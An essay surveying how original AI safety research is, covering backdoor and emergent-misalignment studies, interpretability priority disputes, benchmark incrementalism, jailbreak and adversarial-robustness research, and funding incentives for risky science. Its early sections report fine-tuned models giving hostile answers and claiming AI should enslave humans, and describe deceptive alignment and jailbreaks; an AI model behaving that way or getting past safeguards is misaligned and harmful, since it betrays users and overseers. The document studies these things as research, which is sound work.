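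The team borrowed its technique from computer security, where a secret trigger is called a backdoor or trojan. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that finding trojans and finding deceptive alignment are nearly the same technical problem. In both cases a model misbehaves only on rare inputs that testers are unlikely to try. The comparison is useful for building detectors. But an attacker normally plants a trojan, and Hubinger and colleagues contributed an explanation of how a model might acquire similar behaviour without an attacker.

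### Emergent misalignment

The most recent of the five ideas was discovered by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The trained model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers adapted the examples from Hubinger's backdoor experiment and used a training method that OpenAI sells to any customer.

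A partial precedent came in 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training, even on harmless data, could weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. Betley's models, by contrast, still refused many such requests, but their outputs included unprompted claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered more than the code itself.

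Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, the team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Few papers come with such a direct measure of novelty, and it avoids hindsight because the raters did not know which results were real. Emergent misalignment is a new result obtained with standard methods, so a novelty measure based on reference lists would probably miss it.

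The result also led to one of the better applications of sparse autoencoders. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers used them to find a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in the misaligned models, and showed that adjusting that feature could strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour.

### Did safety researchers reinvent other people's work?

In a series of posts in 2023, Casper accused safety researchers who study interpretability of repeatedly renaming or rebuilding ideas from elsewhere. Casper's main example was superposition. Since at least 2012, machine learning researchers had been studying "entangled" representations, in which neurons and concepts do not match one to one, and had developed many ways to disentangle them. Casper also noted that explaining a network as a set of small algorithms resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which has its own textbooks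 and is known to be very hard.

Some readers agreed, and one saw the same habit in safety research on learning human values. Others thought Casper had exaggerated, arguing that resembling program synthesis is not the same as reinventing it, and that groups in every field work on the same idea under different names. With hindsight, a critic can find a forerunner for almost any paper. One reader asked for cases where somebody had claimed a result as new when it was already in an earlier paper. Another argued that restating an old idea can be productive, because nobody sees all the consequences of what they already know.

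The readers also discussed causal scrubbing, a method for testing an explanation of what a network computes. One said it looked close to earlier work on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that they had known that work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. On this account, only the citations were at fault, but a newcomer would not have learned of the earlier work from the post.

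Casper was milder in the interview with Filan, saying that studying one thing under two vocabularies can enrich it, as when mathematicians developed two definitions of computation. As an example of the drawbacks, Casper cited a 2022 Anthropic paper that reduced superposition by making neurons compete to be active. Disentanglement researchers had used such competition for years, along with other methods. Filan objected that the paper called the technique by its usual name, so Anthropic's researchers had hardly reinvented it. Casper agreed that they probably knew the background, but said the problem was that a wider community reads Anthropic's papers and misses comparable ones from elsewhere.

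*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives some of the history behind the quarrel. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image classifiers. Looking for algorithms inside the network was new in that field, where the usual method was to highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. The researchers then moved to language models, whose internals specialists in language processing had been studying since about 2016. Many of these specialists did not know about the newcomers, who mostly shared their work on forums and in private chat groups until mid-2023. The specialists later complained on social media that the newcomers tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools.

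Saphra and Wiegreffe also give an example close to what the sceptical reader asked for. A popular 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching, which swaps part of a network's internal state to see what changes, to a paper from that year, but two papers had already used it in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues cited one of the 2020 papers a year after the guide appeared, so the error did not last long. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who write from the language-processing side, also recognise real advances by the newcomers, such as the discovery of pairs of components that work together to continue a repeated pattern.

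The charge is strongest when it is about forgotten lessons. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that some of their tests appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they developed stricter controls. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions. But Korznikov's stricter test, which used partly random autoencoders, came only in 2026, after several years of heavy investment in the method.

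It is weakest where the two sides were solving different problems. Bricken and colleagues point out that they were looking for more features than the network has neurons, which makes the mathematics very different from that of most work on sparse disentanglement. The communities have also moved closer together. Saphra co-wrote Barez and colleagues' survey, which traces current methods to both traditions.

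### Insularity

The complaint extends beyond interpretability. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late-2025 article in the online publication Transformer, describes a field that built its own training programmes, funders and forums because universities were slow and had long dismissed worries about advanced AI as fringe. The field's researchers often live, work and socialise together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The article argues that ideas therefore get too little scrutiny and that research gathers in a few clusters. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is part of the network the article criticises.

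Some of the researchers interviewed defended not publishing in academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. Safety researchers had given David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, less flattering reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

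Company secrecy is another barrier. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. This could make published research look more cautious than the ideas inside the company.

Readers of Transformer disputed the article's description of the field today. One called most of the critique "a few years out of date", because training programmes now recruit widely and research takes place in companies, government institutes, universities and non-profits. Another said that most participants in MATS, a large training programme, publish at a main conference. The count of conference papers partly supports them, since most recent safety papers have no link to the well-known safety organisations or funders. But the article is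 mostly about the people who set the field's priorities, and a small group can do that while writing few of its papers. Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, but neither the article nor these readers measured whether safety researchers are more insular than other specialists.

Insularity could help or hurt novelty. A closed group may mistake an old idea for a new one, or converge on a fashionable method. It can also protect an idea that outsiders would reject. For example, Hubinger and colleagues wrote about deceptive alignment when no model could plausibly show it, and a conference reviewer in 2019 might reasonably have asked for an experiment.

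### Why famous cases are a biased sample

These five histories cannot show what a typical safety paper is like, because people remember papers that named a problem, surprised their readers or changed how companies train models. If one safety paper in twenty contains a new problem or a surprising result, and such papers are twenty times as likely as the rest to become famous, they will make up about half of the famous papers. Someone who knew only the famous papers would then overestimate the share of such work in the field by a factor of about ten.

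Fame can also cause the opposite error, making obscure papers look more original than they were. Thousands of people have had a reason to look for precursors of RLHF, and they have found them as far back as 1929. Nobody has searched that hard for the precursors of an obscure paper. Case histories of well-known ideas also leave out combinations that failed, which makes recombination look more reliable than it is. A fairer set would sample safety papers at random from a single year, trace each one with the same effort, and do the same for other machine learning papers.

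## Safety research organised around benchmarks

People complain more about incrementalism in ordinary papers than in famous ones, and the complaint is strongest where many papers compete on the same benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring a system's responses. In AI safety, the inputs might be harmful requests, and the score might be the share that a model refuses.

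### Why small gains are cheap

A researcher who starts from a benchmark already has a problem, a dataset, scoring code and earlier results to compare against. They then have to change a method, rerun the test and report the difference. Conference reviewers can also easily justify accepting a paper that reports a higher score, whereas someone who poses a new problem has to persuade them that it matters. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark as an implicit competition that affects where effort and money go. AI agents that can optimise a score with little help make such papers even easier to produce.

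Some small gains on benchmarks are due to chance. HarmBench, a common test of whether models refuse harmful requests, contains 410 requests. If an attack's true success rate is 60 per cent, chance typically moves the rate measured on 410 requests by about 2.4 percentage points. A team that tried ten equally good variants, with results that varied independently, would expect the best to score about 3.7 points above the true rate, and could then publish an improvement that did not exist. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

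A real gain in a benchmark score may also do little for safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 per cent relied on pass-fail rates, which count every failure equally. They suggest weighting the rates by how often people make each kind of request. In the real conversations they used, 0.05 per cent of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93 per cent concerned sexual content. Raising the refusal rate for each by one percentage point would stop about 5 answers on self-harm and 593 on sexual content in every million requests of all kinds, although a single answer about self-harm may do far more damage.

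Benchmarks also draw attention to problems that have already been described. Yu and colleagues judged that 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested only known risks in predetermined ways, and that just two could reveal unforeseen behaviour.

### Adversarial robustness: many papers, few lasting defences

Thousands of people have worked on the well-defined problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept a list of papers on the subject that had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A classifier that Waseda University trained on the list had found another 2,806 papers by September 2026. That figure is approximate because it includes every paper the classifier scored at 40 per cent or higher.

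Many of the papers proposed defences that other researchers repeatedly showed did not work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the pattern back to Carlini and David Wagner, who evaded ten methods for detecting altered images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year and got past seven. Most of the defences had hidden the classifier's mistakes from the usual search without making it much more reliable, and slightly different searches found the mistakes.

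Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen newer defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke them all. As Carlini (2020) explains in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, ten of the thirteen papers had at least attempted the right kind of test, an attack designed for the specific defence. But their attacks were too weak, and the defences failed in much the same way as those of 2018, even though the papers argued at length that they did not have that flaw. The team had picked defences that looked interesting, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. Carlini also took part in all three rounds of re-testing, but other people can check a successful attack.

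Carlini blamed incentives as well as the difficulty of the work. Each recent conference had received between fifty and a hundred defences, more than the few qualified reviewers could examine. Researchers who broke their own defence after six months of work would have nothing to publish. Reviewers also tended to reject papers that promised protection only against a limited attacker. This rewarded sweeping claims, which were usually false. Such false breakthroughs seem to have harmed the field more than incremental work has. Carlini wanted to see people "do something incremental, well" instead.

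*RobustBench* (2020) helped to expose defences with overstated robustness by running the same attacks on more than 80 models. A large study had already found that these attacks almost always showed lower robustness than the original papers had reported. *RobustBench* also invited outsiders to design attacks for particular defences, so that researchers would not simply learn to pass the standard test.

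More reliable measurement did not lead to lasting progress. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed that the best scores on a standard set of small images rose roughly linearly until 2020, then levelled off over the next four years. Carlini also broke a defence from a leading security conference by changing one character of code, which cut its accuracy under attack to 5 per cent. The original test had shown accuracy rising under attack, which should have made the researchers suspicious.

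The benchmark may have been a poor target. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack changes images so heavily that simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still found no defence that was robust in practice, came with proofs of robustness and worked on large models.

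### Language models made the problem harder

Researchers have since turned to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini co-wrote the paper, so it partly continues the same argument.

In the image problem, an attacker could change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, and an attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. For language models, nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer, and an attacker can type anything. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. Automated searches found the worst cases for images better than people did, but the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. A language model's defence may therefore pass every automated test and still fail against a human expert.

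Researchers often use a language model to judge whether another model's answer is harmful. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat an experiment.

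Rando and colleagues discuss several replies, including that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always going to be messier, and that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that the second is probably true for typical attacks, but see little improvement against the most determined attackers. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding choose narrow problems with formal definitions, and say that studies of real security can be less precise if the danger is clear. The advice is sensible, because a precise definition lets researchers see whether they are making progress, but it does not make progress any more likely. The image problem was also narrow and formal, and a decade of work did not solve it.

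### When is a jailbreak paper new?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model past its safeguards. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post for ICLR's 2025 blog track, Rando complains that jailbreak research has become "a new ImageNet competition", referring to the contest in which teams competed for higher accuracy in image recognition. Rando asks researchers to decide before starting whether they expect to find a new vulnerability that helps explain how security fails, or only a better way to exploit a known one. A typical paper of the second sort modifies a method that already works on certain models and reports a success rate 5 per cent higher.

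By this standard, breaking a defence that its developers claim is robust can be a contribution, and so can finding a weakness in a new kind of product. Getting around a patch with a small change to the original attack adds little, because everyone already knows that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Rando also notes researchers still test models with an early automated attack and ignore its slightly better successors. If so, even other specialists have had little use for the improvements.

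The post records three objections. The first is that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should share the job. Rando agrees, but thinks it still helps for researchers to ask early whether their work is important. Some colleagues argued that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but would prefer newcomers to learn on more promising problems. Others said that systems really are getting safer. Rando attributes most of that improvement to companies surrounding their models with extra components that outsiders cannot inspect.

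Rando surveyed the literature but did not count how many papers fail the test, so the claim that most look alike is an expert's impression. Two specialists could check it by applying the test to the 286 conference papers on red-teaming in the LessWrong count. They would first have to agree on how different two vulnerabilities must be to count as separate discoveries, because a broad enough category would include every jailbreak.

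### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Even a large gain on a safety benchmark may involve no new safety idea. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when people present improvements in a model's general capability as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum that best separates the models:

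capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled result on a test and w is the test's weight. This single score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in results across all twelve tests. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

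ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the gap between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models look safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
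| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
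| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely rise with capability, so a developer can raise them by training a bigger model. Jailbreak tests are not in that half, so the research that Rando finds repetitive at least concerns a problem that training a bigger model does not solve on its own.

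Whether a calibration benchmark tracks accuracy can depend on the formula used to score it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model always claims 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another always claims 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, a common measure of error, are 0.09 and 0.24, because the Brier score also improves with accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

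Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the same model with and without the safety technique. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop following such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. In work on images corrupted by noise or blur, for example, researchers adjusted for general accuracy at first but gradually stopped doing so.

### Objections and newer results

Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post about the study, questioned what the correlations mean. One pointed out that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. Choosing different models could also change the correlation. The researchers agreed that their figures describe a particular set of models, but defended the figures as a starting point for predicting which problems will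 persist. Another reader noted that a benchmark can have a high correlation even if scores hardly differ between models, in which case nobody could advertise much progress on it. One of the researchers largely agreed.

The small number of models also makes these correlations uncertain. With 26 independent models, TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 would have a 95 per cent interval of about 0.62 to 0.91, and Discrim-Eval's 0.33 would have one of about −0.06 to 0.64. The high correlations are fairly secure, but some of the low ones may not be low. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with benchmarks for AI agents. Two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across eighteen.

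They also found that a model could do well on one benchmark, R-Judge, without telling safe behaviour from unsafe. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions, 52.7 per cent of which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Always answering "unsafe" makes these 1 and 0.527, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

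That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent.

The largest update is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. BBQ, often the only bias test in recent commercial releases, shows how this can happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests.

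How benchmarks collect and score answers predicted their agreement with each other better than the concepts they were supposed to measure did. A method that improves scores on one benchmark may therefore be tuned to multiple-choice questions or a particular judge. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove that safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

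### When small steps add up

ImageNet, which Rando uses as a warning, is also the best-known success of benchmark-driven research. The winning error rate in its annual contest fell from about 28 per cent in 2010 to under 3 per cent in 2017. Most years brought modest gains, but in 2012 a neural network cut the error by more than a third, and the shared test made the size of that advance hard to dispute. Other researchers could build on the winning networks and use them for other tasks. A slightly stronger jailbreak is less useful to build on, because it may stop working when a company updates its model.

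A new benchmark can also introduce an idea missing from earlier ones. A model can get a perfect score on a refusal test by refusing everything, so researchers created tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on these tests. When a developer reports both scores, readers can see whether an apparent improvement in safety is just excessive caution.

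## Theory and field studies of scientific risk-taking

Benchmark papers are a fairly safe choice for a researcher, while someone who takes on a harder problem may work for two years without getting results. Several economists, sociologists and biologists have studied how this difference in risk affects what scientists work on. Most of their evidence comes from biomedicine.

### Why a sensible researcher may pick the less valuable project

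Suppose that a researcher can choose between two projects that take equally long. The safe one has a 90 per cent chance of a result worth 1 to the field, and the risky one has a 15 per cent chance of a result worth 20. Their expected values are

safe: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9

risky: 0.15 × 20 = 3.0

On average, the field would gain more than three times as much from the risky project as from the safe one. But a researcher who needs one result to keep a job would have an 85 per cent chance of losing it with the risky project, compared with 10 per cent with the safe one. The slow recognition of novel papers adds to the danger. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (Yu, Rahwan and Jia, 2025) found a similar delay for papers whose references do not cite one another.

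Even a researcher with a secure job may prefer the safe project, because a reward twenty times as large rarely makes someone twenty times as happy. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the reward, and the field rewards results in proportion to their value, the safe project is worth 0.9 to the researcher and the risky one is worth 0.15 × √20, or about 0.67. The two projects would be equally attractive only if the field rewarded the risky result 36 times as much as the safe one.

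Spreading risk across several projects reduces it. A group that runs ten independent risky projects has an 80 per cent chance of at least one success, and with fifteen projects the chance is 91 per cent. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, the sociologist James Evans suggests rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding people independently of any project so that they can combine safe and risky work.

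Caution can also spread without anybody calculating the odds. If fifty laboratories do only safe projects and fifty do only risky ones, and each closes unless it gets a result, about 45 safe laboratories and seven or eight risky ones remain after one round. If the survivors train the heads of the next hundred laboratories, who copy their habits, the share doing risky work falls from 50 per cent to 14 per cent, and after another round to less than 3 per cent. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a process of this kind over 1,000 rounds. Risk-taking was more likely to prevail when a risky success earned a larger reward. Larger rewards for risky successes would therefore encourage risk-taking whether caution comes from choice or from selection, but somebody would first have to work out which successes had been risky.

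*New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) found that professors' willingness to take risks in their personal lives strongly predicted how risky they considered their research. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a field may be cautious partly because cautious people chose to enter it.

### Judging plans and judging results

Most scientists face two kinds of review. Grant panels judge a project before anyone has done it (ex ante review), and journals and conferences judge the finished work (ex post review). Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, argue that the two push researchers towards different questions. They assume that scientists value a study for changing beliefs:

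value of a study = Σ (probability of an outcome × value of the change in belief it causes)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. A researcher with an unpopular view may think a study is very likely to surprise the field. If the researcher is right, reviewers of the finished paper will be surprised and will value it. But reviewers of the proposal can use only their own probabilities, and they think such a surprise is unlikely.

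Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Suppose that 70 per cent of scientists are sure there is none and 30 per cent are sure there is. Scientists who turn out to be wrong value the result at 1, and those who turn out to be right value it at 0.

| Who is valuing the experiment | Value |
|---|---|
| A researcher who only wants to learn | 0 |
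| A believer in Martian life who wants to publish | 0.7 |
| A disbeliever who wants to publish | 0.3 |
| Grant reviewers who consider only what they would learn themselves | 0 |
| Grant reviewers who consider what the whole field would learn | 0.42 |

The last figure is an average across reviewers. The 70 per cent who are disbelievers expect 30 per cent of the field to change its mind, and the other 30 per cent expect 70 per cent to do so, which gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

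The discount is largest for the rarest opinions. If a share q of the field agrees with the researcher, the researcher expects to surprise the remaining 1 − q, while the reviewers on average expect 2q(1 − q) to be surprised. The reviewers' average valuation is therefore 2q times the researcher's. This ratio is 60 per cent for the believer in Martian life, and would be 20 per cent if only a tenth of the field shared the researcher's view.

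People are seldom completely certain, so Gross and Bergstrom also modelled weaker beliefs. Researchers who wanted to publish did best with questions on which their peers strongly, but not overwhelmingly, disagreed with them, because people who are almost certain will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. Researchers who wanted a grant did best with questions on which opinion was evenly divided. Reviewers who consider only what they would learn themselves will reject studies that could settle a dispute, because each side expects to be proved right. Gross and Bergstrom think that meeting as a panel may help, because reviewers then discover that their colleagues disagree.

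They also cite a survey of scientists who had received Fast Grants, which paid for Covid-19 research at short notice. Of these scientists, 78 per cent said that with steady and unrestricted funding they would change their research "a lot", and 44 per cent said they would pursue ideas that others consider unlikely. These answers fit the theory, but people do not always do what they say they would.

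"Risk" in this model means disagreeing with one's peers, which is different from having a 15 per cent chance of success. The model doesn't show that grant panels harm science, because someone with an unpopular opinion may be wrong. The model compares questions of equal importance, but Gross and Bergstrom accept that a long shot can be well worth funding when the stakes are high, as with a possible treatment for Covid-19. Many safety researchers would make the same argument for their own long shots.

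### Why rewarding hard work discourages gambles

A funder who tries to solve the problem by paying people who take risks and fail may also pay idle ones, because a failed project looks much the same whether the researcher was bold or idle. In the example of the two projects, suppose that a fifth of researchers do no real work and always fail. Idle researchers then make up 71 per cent of those who fail at the safe project but only 23 per cent of those who fail at the risky one, hardly more than their share of the whole group. Safe projects therefore give much better evidence of whether someone worked hard.

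Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, built a model around this conflict. Let r be the chance that a project yields nothing publishable even if the researcher works as hard as possible, and let e be the researcher's effort, from 0 to 1. In their main numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and the average value of such a result is r, so riskier projects yield better results when they succeed. The expected output is

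output = e × r × (1 − r)

It reaches its maximum of 0.25 with full effort and r = 0.5. Effort costs the researcher 0.1e², and satisfaction again grows with the square root of the reward.

If everyone could see how hard people worked, the field could give each hard-working researcher a reward of 0.25 whatever their results, and nobody would have a reason to avoid risk. When effort is hidden, equal rewards would give people no reason to work, so the field has to reward publication. Researchers then lose out if a project fails, which pushes them towards safe projects. Very large rewards for major discoveries could counter this, and in this example they would raise output to the full 0.25. But they would leave many hard-working people with little, and researchers would be worse off on average. Scientists largely set their own rewards, through hiring and prestige, so Gross and Bergstrom expect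 them to settle on a more equal scheme. Output then falls to about 0.203, 19 per cent below the maximum.

The model's result depends on the assumption that scientists who take greater risks are, at least up to a point, more likely to make important discoveries. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Stephen Curry of the Research on Research Institute doubts that they are. The model also gives each researcher a single project, whereas a real career can mix risky and safe projects. Gross and Bergstrom proved that hidden effort leads to too little risk-taking when effort affects only the chance of publication. For the more realistic case, in which effort also improves the result, they give only a numerical example.

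The model fits university scientists better than company employees. Gross and Bergstrom assume that a scattered community decides scientists' careers based on their publications. A manager at an AI company can watch a safety researcher work and keep paying them after a project fails, so companies could in principle support more risk than universities, provided they want the research.

### What biomedical researchers choose to study

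One way to check the theory is to compare how often scientists make risky choices with how well those choices are rewarded. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013, a preprint of an article published in 2015) does this with about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry. It links two chemicals whenever an article concerned both. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8 per cent of links repeated known ones, 12.4 per cent joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a new chemical.

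These shares hardly changed, even though the number of untried links for each known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most of the untried links may be worthless, but Foster and colleagues argue that scientists fail to take full advantage of the rest.

Riskier papers earned more citations. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link between known chemicals and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. These differences are small next to the twentyfold difference in the worked example. If nine in ten projects that repeat known links led to a publication, a project with a new chemical would have to succeed about 58 per cent of the time to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues doubt that the success rate is that high, and conclude that citations alone do not make up for the risk. They suggest that some scientists take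 the risk in the hope of exceptional recognition, since winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists.

The evidence is correlational. It also lacks the most important number, the success rate of each kind of project, because failed projects leave no abstracts. Prize winners may have had more money or ability than other scientists, and the comparison leaves out people who took the same risks and failed. Repeating a known link is not always a cautious choice either, because the repeated link could come from a replication or from a new method applied to a familiar pair. Repeating the study on AI safety would first require a standard list of concepts, which machine learning lacks.

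### Funding that tolerates early failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on earlier work and advised Capecchi to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH awarded the grant, and Capecchi spent almost all of it on the third project, which worked. The reviewers who renewed the grant in 1984 wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize.

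Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story but accept that it may be unusual. To find out whether funding terms matter more generally, they compared the NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder. A typical NIH grant paid for a specified project for three to five years, and the NIH was unforgiving of failure when deciding on renewals. HHMI chose people instead of projects, usually appointed them for five years, and was lenient at the first review. Even scientists who lost their appointment received two more years of support.

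Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended largely on grants such as those from the NIH. They dropped people who had no good match in the other group, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed. They estimate that HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent, the number among the most-cited 5 per cent by 55 per cent, and the number among the top 1 per cent by 97 per cent. HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and used newer keywords.

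They also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of bolder choices, but it is a weak one. Total output rose by about as much, although the two estimates come from slightly different comparisons.

The two groups performed about equally for the first three years after appointment, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who compared them at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no advantage.

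HHMI did not choose people at random, so the study is weaker evidence than an experiment, though stronger than a simple correlation. The selection committee may have spotted scientists who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI scientists also had more money than those on NIH grants and produced no more papers per dollar. Because HHMI combined long appointments with freedom, money and expert feedback, the comparison can't show which of these mattered. The results may not apply to junior safety researchers, because most of the HHMI scientists already ran successful laboratories and were close to tenure.

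*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), which asked professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research, suggests that job security affects risk-taking. On average, a longer grant did not significantly increase professors' willingness to take risks, but the effect was larger for those with tenure than for those without it. *Beginner's Charm* reports that a paper's disruption ranking had a correlation of 0.11 with the share of first-time authors on the team and −0.08 with the share of senior authors. If insecurity were the main cause of caution, one would expect the opposite, with newcomers doing the least original work. However, both correlations are weak, and many first-time authors may be students working on a topic that their supervisor chose.

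### How reviewers score novel proposals

Grant reviewers have a reputation for disliking new ideas, which is hard to test because a novel proposal may deserve its low score. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 researchers. Each researcher scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them.

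Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant reviewers. Because reviewers were assigned at random, closeness caused this gap. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. A funder that sends unusual safety proposals to generalists and standard ones to specialists might therefore get scores it can't fairly compare.

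Boudreau and colleagues' better-known finding is that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They could not assign novelty at random, so this result is a correlation. It also depends heavily on the statistical controls, without which the gap was only 0.25 points and indistinguishable from zero. The estimate uses just 689 of the 2,130 scores, or roughly fifty proposals at about 14 reviewers each. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, while a little novelty raised scores. Reviewers may also have been right that the most novel ideas were less likely to help patients. The study's evidence about specialists is much firmer than its evidence of a bias against novelty, for which it is often cited.

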